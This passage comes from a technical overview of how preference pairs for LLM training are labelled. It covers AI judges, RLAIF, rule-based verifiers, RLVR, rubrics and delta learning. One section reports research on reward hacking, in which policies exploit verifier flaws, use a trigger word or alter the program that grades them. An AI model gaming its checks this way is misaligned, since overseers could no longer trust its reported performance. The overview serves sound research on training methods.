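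Members of a constitutional panel choose the criteria, which annotators usually have no say in. But they may never see how the judge applies those criteria, whereas annotators work with particular answers. A panel could agree that a model should respect religious belief, for example, and then object to half of the labels a judge produces from that principle. Showing the panel a sample of labelled pairs before training would give it a better idea of what its principles mean in practice. The developer still picks the judge and the prompts.

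Inverse Constitutional AI starts with people's labels and uses a language model to extract principles that could explain them. This could help designers notice a preference nobody intended to teach, such as one for longer answers. But a short list of principles may not explain all the labels, and several lists might explain them about equally well.

### How AI labels compare with human labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels directly, which Bai and colleagues had not done, on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 policy, and new human evaluators judged the results. The supervised baseline was the same small model before reinforcement learning.

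| How often people preferred the first model | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over the supervised baseline | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF over the supervised baseline | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with a judge the size of the policy, over the baseline | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct RLAIF over the baseline | 74% | 66% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF weren't statistically significant. Both methods produced longer answers than the baseline, which could have swayed the evaluators, but both still beat the baseline after the researchers adjusted for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method gave a meaningful improvement after the same kind of adjustment.

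Using a judge no larger than the policy reduced the win rate on summaries only from 71% to 68%. When both methods used this small judge, people preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time. Turning the judge's preferences into labels and then into a reward model may therefore lose some useful information.

For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each answer separately and judged 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. This measure doesn't capture whether the answers were useful, so a bland refusal could score as well as a careful explanation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an overview of training methods, reports that basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, which led the HRLAIF team to combine AI and human feedback.

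Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels and found no improvement over human labels alone. They thought other ways of combining them might work better.

The reward models differed only in who labelled their training pairs, so this is good evidence about the labels themselves on these tasks. It is less direct evidence for DPO, because the study used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a reward model can smooth over some inconsistent labels before they affect the policy.

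### Would imitating the judge work as well?

Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another. A developer with access to a strong model could also train the policy to imitate answers written by that model. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a policy learns more from a strong model's labels than from that model's answers.

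They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, and trained several open models with and without AI feedback. In the AI feedback version, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the model, and DPO trained the model on GPT-4's labels. In the supervised versions, the model imitated either GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

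AI feedback usually beat imitation of GPT-3.5 by more than 10 points on AlpacaEval. But imitating GPT-4 consistently matched or beat AI feedback. Imitating GPT-4 raised Mistral's score by about 20 points, compared with 14.4 from DPO on GPT-4's labels. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers for imitation and labelled the pairs, DPO added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

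Sharma and colleagues conclude that nearly all the improvement came from using a judge, GPT-4, that was stronger than GPT-3.5, which wrote the supervised data. In their view, GPT-4's labels mainly made up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers. They suggest that developers update the supervised data before crediting AI feedback for a better model.

A simulation with 100 possible answers illustrates one reason why imitating a strong model can work better than AI feedback. The weak model's answers were mostly around the 40th percentile for quality, and the strong model's were around the 80th. AI feedback improved the weak model, but it could reinforce only answers that the weak model already produced. Imitating the strong model therefore gave a better average result.

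The choice of base model also mattered. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference pairs of Mistral 7B and Llama 7B to see whether better pairs would help the weaker Llama model. With Mistral's pairs, Llama rose only from 45.0 to 47.6. Mistral fell from 71.1 to 68.5 with Llama's pairs. Some models may benefit little from AI feedback however good the labels are.

The study's main weakness is that no people judged the results. GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and graded the final answers. The team argued that this should favour AI feedback, but it could favour imitation even more. Li and colleagues found that preference leakage is stronger after imitation than after DPO, so GPT-4 may have rewarded some of the models trained by imitation for sounding like GPT-4. Human evaluators might have found a smaller gap.

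Sharma and colleagues don't extend their criticism to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A strong language model, by contrast, can write good answers cheaply, and asking it to compare two long answers may cost more than asking it for a new one. They also think AI feedback could be useful for goals other than instruction-following, such as safety, or where the policy already produces some excellent answers for the judge to pick out.

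This criticism only partly fits Lee and colleagues' results. Their summarisation baseline was trained on Reddit users' summaries, and people preferred RLAIF's summaries to the Reddit users' 79% of the time. The supervised data was weak, so imitating a stronger model might have worked just as well. The good result with a small judge doesn't rule this out, because even a small model may recognise a better summary than a typical Reddit user writes. The criticism explains their self-judging experiment on helpful dialogue less well, because the judge was no stronger than the starting policy.

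LLM-jp-4 resembles the case where Sharma and colleagues found the least benefit, since one model supplied most of the supervised answers and also judged the pairs. But LLM-jp's policy wrote both answers in each pair, while in the earlier study the stronger model wrote one of them. Repeating the earlier test with pairs written entirely by the policy would show whether a policy trained to imitate a model can still learn much from that model's judgments.

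Recent overviews still rely on the earlier comparisons. Liu and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues for the claim that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites the same work more cautiously, as evidence that RLAIF can be competitive in some settings. Both earlier comparisons used models that are now several generations old. Newer judges may give better labels, but newer models also write better answers to imitate, so it isn't clear which approach has gained more.

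Qian's experiment is more recent and uses DPO, but it is very small. After training on 89 AI-labelled pairs, the model won 18 of 24 comparisons with its earlier version, lost 2 and tied 4. A later version, trained on 240 pairs with an extra term in the loss, did no better than the first. The same AI judge labelled the training data and decided these comparisons, and there was no comparison model trained on human labels. The experiment shows that 89 labels can teach a small model the judge's preferences, but not whether readers share them.

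## Which preferences can a rule-based verifier label?

A rule-based verifier can label a preference when the better answer has a property that a program can test, such as the right final number. The program gives the same result every time, regardless of the order of the answers. But the label covers only the property being tested, and the test can be wrong.

### Three kinds of check

In mathematics, the verifier finds the final answer in the model's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Comparing the raw text would treat 2/4 and 0.5 as different answers, so better checkers allow a small numerical tolerance or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an open-source checker called Math-Verify on NuminaMath, a large collection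 of maths problems. The problem set was first filtered to remove proofs, which are hard to check by matching answers, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right without any useful reasoning.

For code, the verifier runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Each comparison is a unit test. An incorrect program can pass every test if none of them covers the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the tests use [3, 1, 2] and [5, 9, 7]. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number passes both. For [4, 4, 1] it returns 4 instead of 1, but neither test includes a repeated number.

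Format instructions are often the easiest to check. A program can check "under 100 words, in three bullet points, without the word 'very'" with a word count, a bullet count and a text search. For Lambert's goldfish poem, it would split the text into sentences and check that each starts with g. This would catch a chosen poem that ignored the instruction.

### From pass or fail to a DPO pair

The policy generates $k$ answers to a prompt, and the verifier checks each one. A passing answer is then paired with a failing one, with the passing answer labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. Lanchantin and colleagues picked both at random. If every answer passes or every answer fails, the prompt yields no pair.

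If the policy passes with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of a usable pair is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

The first term subtracted is the chance that all the answers pass, and the second is the chance that they all fail.

| Chance of passing on one try | Usable pair from 8 answers | Usable pair from 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 26% |
| 10% | 57% | 96% |
| 25% | 90% | Over 99% |
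| 50% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | 96% |
| 99% | 8% | 26% |

A prompt rarely yields a preference pair if the policy almost always or almost never solves it. In one of Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, roughly half of the maths problems in each batch gave no pair. Generating more answers per prompt helps, but the developer has to generate all of them and then trains on only two.

When a task has several tests, a rule-based verifier can label a preference pair even if no answer passes them all. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three programs. Program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 3, and C passes only test 1. A Pareto-dominates C, meaning that it passes every test C passes and at least one more, so A can be the chosen answer and C the rejected one. Neither A nor C dominates B, because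 both fail the one test that B passes.

Counting the passed tests would also put A above B, but counting can mislead, as a controlled experiment shows. A small policy had to write a program that returns one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11 and a combined word for multiples of both. Only one of the 60 test inputs, 33, is a multiple of both. Partway through training, a policy rewarded for the share of tests passed was passing 98% of the tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. A policy trained on dominance comparisons had a 99% chance. It used POLPO, Yamashita and colleagues' extension of the DPO loss from single pairs to all the dominance relations in a group of answers.

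### The first gains on reasoning

Verified pairs attracted attention in 2024, when repeated rounds of DPO had improved chat models but done little for reasoning. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on about 7,500 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a solution passed if its final answer exactly matched the reference. They made ten pairs per problem. They also added the dataset's human-written solution to the passing answers, so that a problem the model never solved could still give a pair.

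Standard DPO on these pairs raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, slightly below the 63.5% reached by imitating the human-written solutions. Pang and colleagues then added a second term to the loss that rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer, and accuracy reached 73.1%. Three more rounds of training on new pairs from the improved model raised accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%.

The extra term seems to have helped because standard DPO had been lowering the probability of the correct solutions as well as the wrong ones. Lanchantin and colleagues later tried the same term with newer answers and a different model and saw no benefit. In their runs, the probability of the chosen answers hadn't fallen much even without the term.

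### RLVR: the result becomes the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same check but makes no pair. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines its objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big], \qquad R(x,y) \in \{0,1\}$$

where $R$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The average of such a reward is the probability of acceptance, so RLVR trains the policy to be accepted as often as possible. This is the same as being correct only if the verifier makes no mistakes.

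The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25. In the version that Lanchantin and colleagues used, each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers pass or all fail, every advantage is zero.

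GRPO therefore needs the same mixture of passes and failures as DPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards amounts to a weighted contrastive loss, a description that also fits DPO. The main practical differences are that GRPO learns from all the answers in a group and normally needs them to come from the current policy, while DPO needs only two answers, which can be old or come from another model.

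### DPO and RLVR on the same verified tasks

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and GRPO, using the same maths problems and the same checker. They varied how often the policy generated new answers. In offline DPO, all the answers came from the starting model, while in online DPO and GRPO the policy wrote new ones for every update.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
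|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, new answers every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The last four rows are too close to rank, since the standard errors are over 1 point on Math500 and about 5 on AMC23. Offline DPO is clearly behind on the first two tests. Training on fairly recent answers mattered more here than whether the method used pairs or rewards. Using every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer made no substantial difference, so DPO seems to have lost little by ignoring most of the group.

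The experiment used only one starting model, but Llama was a good choice. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, reports that random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's score on the same 500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse. An improvement in a Llama model is therefore better evidence than one in a Qwen model that the labels taught the model something.

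Yamashita and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, using eight new answers per prompt and training DPO on every dominance pair. For each task, the table shows the better of two GRPO versions, one that rewards only complete success and one that rewards the share of checks passed. The scores are percentages of prompts on which the model passed every check.

| Task and model | Before training | GRPO | DPO |
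|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems, Qwen3-0.6B | 30.0 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
| Short Python problems, Qwen3-4B | 62.4 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| Introductory contest problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 20.5 | 23.6 | 21.7 |
| One to five format and content constraints, Qwen3-4B | 27.1 | 57.1 | 61.0 |

GRPO scored slightly higher than DPO on code but lower on one set of instructions, and the two were nearly tied on a second set, at 89.1 and 89.0. POLPO scored higher than both on all of these tasks, but its developers ran the comparison. Neither study gives a strong reason to prefer RLVR to DPO if the policy keeps generating new answers.

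### Correct answers that fail

Maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on one of the harder datasets. For example, a checker may not recognise "180 minutes" as "3 hours", or 90° as 0.5π. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and it agreed closely with people on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93).

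In DPO, correct answers that a rule-based verifier marks wrong end up among the rejected answers. Suppose a verifier rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the policy is right half the time, about 12% of the rejected answers are correct. If it is right 90% of the time, 56% are. When one of these is paired with an accepted answer, both answers are correct, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the notation the verifier can parse.

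This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are spread evenly, but in practice they tend to cluster on particular problems. A problem where the checker rejects every correct answer gives no pair. Even so, in one audit of about 226,000 rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% were correct.

The labels a maths checker gives can depend heavily on its configuration. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. A recipe that names its checker but not the configuration therefore omits a detail that can change many of its labels.

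Tests for code can also reject working solutions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model writes a fix, and tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the tests required particular implementation details or checked functions that the task didn't mention.

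The Decoder also applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, which overstates the finding. The audit covered 138 tasks and found about 82 of them flawed, which is at least 16% of the benchmark. People had checked the tasks when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, so human review doesn't guarantee good tests. SWE-bench Verified measures models and is not a set of DPO pairs, but using its tests to label such pairs would put working fixes among the rejected answers.

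### Wrong answers that pass

The same benchmark also accepts some wrong fixes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that used an automated search for weaknesses. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the search found a wrong fix that passed the tests.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such tests affect training. In a preregistered experiment, Zhang trained two versions of a small Qwen coding model on 250 Python problems, one using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about 105 per problem. The weaker original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but the two versions finished within 0.2 points of each other on new problems.

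Zhang then examined all 2,821 answers that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% were definitely wrong. The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so these errors bias the labels rather than adding random noise. But the share of wrongly accepted answers didn't grow during training, even after 800 steps, twice the length of the original run. The untrained model had already been making the same mistakes, so training seems to have preserved some of them without teaching the model to exploit the tests. Zhang tested only small models, however.

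To reverse a DPO label, a verifier must accept a wrong answer and reject a correct one on the same prompt. If its only mistake is accepting wrong answers, the worst it can produce is a pair of wrong answers. Outright reversal is therefore fairly unlikely, but training on such a pair can still teach the policy to prefer one error over another.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Some policies learn to satisfy the verifier in a way its designers didn't intend, a form of reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. In one controlled arithmetic experiment, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word, even if the answer was wrong. The policy learned to use the word, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. Random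 errors mostly slowed learning, although in some studies they also lowered the final accuracy.

A check can also be too narrow. In a test of logical reasoning, models had to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. After RLVR, one model listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule in up to 74% of the hard tasks. A more serious failure occurred when the model being trained could alter the program that graded it. One small model ended up doing this in 99.9% of its attempts while solving 1.2% of the problems.

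Replacing the program with a more flexible language model doesn't remove the risk. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the answers that the maths checker rejected, and the trained policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned a verifier that was more accurate on a fixed set of answers. During training, the policy found patterns that this verifier mistook for correct answers, and the rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 steps. This kind of verifier is an LLM judge with a reference answer, so it can make the same errors as other LLM judges.

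Nearly all this evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Offline DPO should be less vulnerable to verifier exploits, because the policy writes no new answers during training and so can't find weaknesses in the verifier. Online DPO lets the policy find them, as RLVR does. But even an offline dataset may contain exploits that another model has already found. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first learned to imitate examples, only 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning.

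### What a pass leaves unlabelled

Some rule-based verifiers, such as the one in Pang and colleagues' method, check only the final answer and not the steps that lead to it. Suppose two solutions to a maths problem both end in the correct answer, 42, but one is clear and the other has two errors that cancel out. Both pass, so the verifier can't label either as better. If the flawed solution is then paired with one that ends in 41, DPO trains the model to favour the whole flawed text, including its errors.

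The verifier also can't check whether the written reasoning is honest. The reasoning could describe a check that the model never did, and the answer would still pass. Nor can the verifier label tone or usefulness. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and an answer can meet a requirement for three bullet points without giving any useful advice.

Training can still change properties of the answers that the verifier does not check. In some of Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, answers became drastically shorter and less accurate, although length did not affect the checker's labels. The researchers suspect this happened because the model's answers were mostly either very short or very long.

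In the same study, training on verified maths alone improved general chat only a little, raising the model's Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 34.9. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model as the labeller, raised it to 50.4 but cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. A model trained on both kinds of prompt scored 57.1 on Arena-Hard and 57.3 on Math500. Some Arena-Hard prompts involve maths or code, which may explain why training on verified maths alone raised that score.

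### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric extends checking to open-ended tasks by splitting one broad judgement into smaller ones. A program checks the items it can, and an LLM judges the rest. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each prompt. Another model turned explicit requirements, such as length limits and forbidden words, into small programs. Both steps happen before the policy writes anything, so every answer to a prompt is judged by the same criteria.

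The judge marks each rubric item as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the weighted average is the rubric score $s_r$. The share of programs that the answer passes is $s_c$. The judge also gives an overall score out of ten, which becomes $s_g$ after dividing by ten, because a list of separate items can miss how well an answer works as a whole. The combined score is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

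where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the overall score. If a prompt has no testable requirements, $s_c$ drops out and the divisor becomes $1 + \alpha$.

Suppose a user asks for a condolence note to a colleague, in under 80 words and without the word "loss". Under the rubric, the note should acknowledge what happened (weight 3), offer specific help (weight 2) and suit a colleague (weight 1). Note A is 70 words long but makes only a vague offer of help. Note B is better written but is 95 words long. Neither uses the word "loss".

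| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Programs passed | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Overall score | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Combined score, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.84 | 0.80 |

A judge that gave only an overall score would choose B, but the combined score favours A because B exceeded the word limit. The developer can also see from the separate scores why A won, which isn't possible with a verdict alone. A developer who thinks 15 extra words matter less than a specific offer of help can change the weights.

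Weng and colleagues first tested whether the combined score picks better answers on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. One judge improved from 66.3 to 78.1 and a newer one from 80.0 to 85.1, slightly above the best trained reward model in their comparison, at 84.1. They then used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, and four models improved by between 4.7 and 8.7 points on average over five benchmarks of writing and instruction-following. Those gains are measured against the same models before this training, so on their own they don't show that a rubric works better than a simpler reward. The RewardBench 2 test is more direct evidence, and it is also relevant to DPO because the same scores could label preference pairs.

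*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (2025) makes a similar case for lists of yes-or-no requirements. Gupta and Joshi report that a checklist judge trained better policies than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Weng and colleagues used. If that holds more widely, a judge's score on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to its value as a labeller.

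A judge can still make mistakes on individual items when the judgement is split into a rubric. In one study, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the unmet items on medical rubrics and missed 6.8% of the met ones. On science rubrics, it wrongly credited 19.8% of the unmet items. The criteria themselves can also be inadequate, which a more accurate judge wouldn't fix. Even with a strong judge scoring the rubric, the trained policy lost to the original model on 78.4% of prompts when other judges compared the answers without the rubric.

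### Where people come in

In all of these methods, people decide what counts as a pass but don't compare answers. They choose which tasks to include and often write the reference answers, the tests and the criteria. Lanchantin and colleagues left out proofs, so their pairs contain no preferences about them. The Thomson Reuters experts' lists of what a competent report should contain could serve as rubrics.

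A wrong reference answer can affect every pair that comes from the problem, while an annotator who picks the wrong answer spoils only one label. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found faults in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

Language models can write some of these tests and rubrics, with mixed results. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak ones were defective. Policies also perform worse when trained with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer, scoring 32.0 on a medical benchmark compared with 35.9 when the model saw one.

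Human effort may achieve more if developers first find the weakest tests. Zhang sampled 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and noted which passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These results predicted fairly well where training would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded answers.

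## Can a pair be labelled without comparing the two answers?

A developer can decide the label before either answer exists by generating the two answers in ways that should make one better than the other, usually by changing the prompt or the model. Nobody then has to read the answers, test them or run an AI judge on them.

### Changing the prompt

Lambert's goldfish poems are a prompt-contrast pair, in which the answer written with an extra instruction is chosen over one written without it. The developer has to decide whether the prompt stored with the pair includes that instruction. For example, the question might be why the sky is blue, and the instruction might be to explain it to a ten-year-old. If the stored prompt includes the instruction, as in Lambert's example, the policy learns to follow it when a user gives it. If the developer stores only the question, the policy learns to explain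 things simply even when the user hasn't asked for that.

Pan and colleagues' formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss shows where the second choice leads. If the reference policy writes both answers and $c$ is the instruction, the formula becomes

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

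With $\beta = 1$, this simplifies to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, c)$, so the policy answers every question as if it had been given the instruction. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. An answer that the instruction makes twice as probable has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling, so the policy exaggerates the instruction's effect. Training normally stops well short of this optimum.

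Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show how strong the exaggeration can be in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers that differed in the number of bold section headings.

| Training | Average number of bold headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
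| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Every answer in the DPO pairs had fewer headings than the model already used. Training still pushed the model to use more, because the chosen answers consistently had more headings than the rejected ones. The labels contained no information about how many headings were enough, and the model ended up turning almost every word into a heading.

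Prompt contrast can also go wrong when the developer makes the pairs. If the generator ignores the instruction, the label is close to random. If an instruction to be polite also makes the answers longer, training rewards length as well as politeness. A program can remove pairs in which an answer breaks a simple format instruction, but unintended changes are harder to find because the developer has to think of them before checking for them.

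### Changing the model

Delta learning gives two models the same prompt and always labels the larger model's answer as preferred. Geng and colleagues tested it by removing every strong model from the Tülu 3 preference recipe. They kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the generators, which had included 70-billion-parameter models, with two small models. They also dropped the GPT-4o judge, whose labels had cost about $10,000.

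| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own average | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

On average across 11 benchmarks, the best of the cheap datasets matched the original, although its chosen answers came from a model no better overall than the policy. The policy improved somewhat even when the chosen answers came from a model that scored 11 points lower than it did.

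The result makes sense because DPO pushes a policy toward one answer and away from the other. Mistakes that both generators make equally often largely cancel out, whereas a policy that imitates an answer learns its mistakes along with its strengths. DPO mainly teaches the policy what the larger model does more often than the smaller one, such as checking a calculation. The policy can then do these things more than the larger model does, just as Llama went far beyond three headings.

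On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the policy scored 76.0% before training, Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7% and Llama 3.2 1B scored 44.4%. Training the policy to imitate the 3B model's answers lowered its score to 70.3%, while DPO with the 3B model's answers labelled as preferred over the 1B model's raised it to 81.5%.

In a stricter test, Geng and colleagues used chosen answers that were no better than the policy could already write. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the chosen answers, and a related 3B model wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training the model to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it is less likely to be a general effect of DPO because reversing the labels lowered the score.

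The larger model doesn't always write the better answer, so some of the labels are wrong. GPT-4o compared the answers in the best Qwen dataset and agreed with the size rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, on 80.5% of pairs. Retraining with GPT-4o's labels brought no overall gain, averaging 62.9 against 63.4 with the size rule, although GPT-4o makes mistakes too.

Not every pair of models works. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate samples of their answers from 1 to 5. The policy generally improved more as the gap between the two models' ratings grew, but the gains levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points. Choosing the 72B model's answers over those from the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse than it was before training. In those runs, DPO lowered the probability of both answers. The team suspects this did harm because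 even the rejected answers were much better than the policy's own, so training was suppressing good behaviour.

Ettinger and colleagues found a similar contrast between imitation and DPO in a development version of Olmo 3 Think, which averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Training it to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers reduced this to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B scored 83.2. They suspect that the model had already learned from better examples than these answers. DPO with the same answers chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's raised the average to 72.9, although the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

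The benefit also survived later RLVR. In a single run, the 7B model averaged 74.1 with DPO before RLVR and 71.9 without it.

### What the proof covers

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that sorts points into two groups. Each classifier is defined by a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one, $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle, the accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$.

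A student classifier learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a less accurate teacher, $\theta_r$. With both teachers scaled to length one, its average update points along

$$\theta_c - \theta_r$$

The component of this update along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however weak both teachers are. The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are usually almost perpendicular to the student's errors, so they seldom reinforce the student's errors.

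For example, a student that is 80% accurate might train on pairs from teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. The teachers' cosines are about 0.59 and 0.31, so each update has a component of 0.28 in the right direction. Geng and colleagues calculate that, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

The improvement may be tiny, though. If the errors of all three classifiers are exactly perpendicular, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2%. With unlimited training it would fall to about 57%, below both teachers, because it would eventually point along $\theta_c - \theta_r$ and lose what it had learned before this training. The proof explains why a weak pair can help a stronger student, but it doesn't account for gains of six points in a language model. It is consistent with Ettinger and colleagues' observation that stopping early matters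 in preference tuning.

### A label that identifies the generator

When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, the policy can fit the labels by learning to tell the two models apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a surface feature, such as bullet points, gives away. Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers, the rejected model uses them in a share $p_r$, and the two write independently. A classifier that sees only whether each answer has bullet points, and guesses when both or neither do, identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

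$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers have bullet points, only the chosen answer has them in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), and only the rejected answer has them in 6% (0.2 × 0.3). In the other 38%, the classifier guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is 56% + 19% = 75%, which matches the formula, and it needs no information about which answer is better. Adding more pairs from the same two models would not change this figure.

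An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose half of the prompts are about maths, where the first model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the second 30%, and half are about programming, where the rates are reversed. Over the whole dataset both models use bullet points 55% of the time, and the formula gives 50%, no better than chance. But a policy can recognise a maths question, so within each subject it can still use bullet points to tell the two models' answers apart with 75% accuracy.

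Generating answers with many models can weaken the shortcut. If a judge picks the better answer in each pair, a model that often uses bullet points will write the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others. These cases balance out if bullet points are unrelated to the judge's choices. But LLM judges' choices often depend on length and format, and better models may also write longer answers, so using many models is likely to reduce the bias without removing it.

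Curci and colleagues measured how often the chosen answer was longer in the original OLMo 2 preference data, which was built using many generators and an LLM judge, and in several single-pair datasets with the same prompts.

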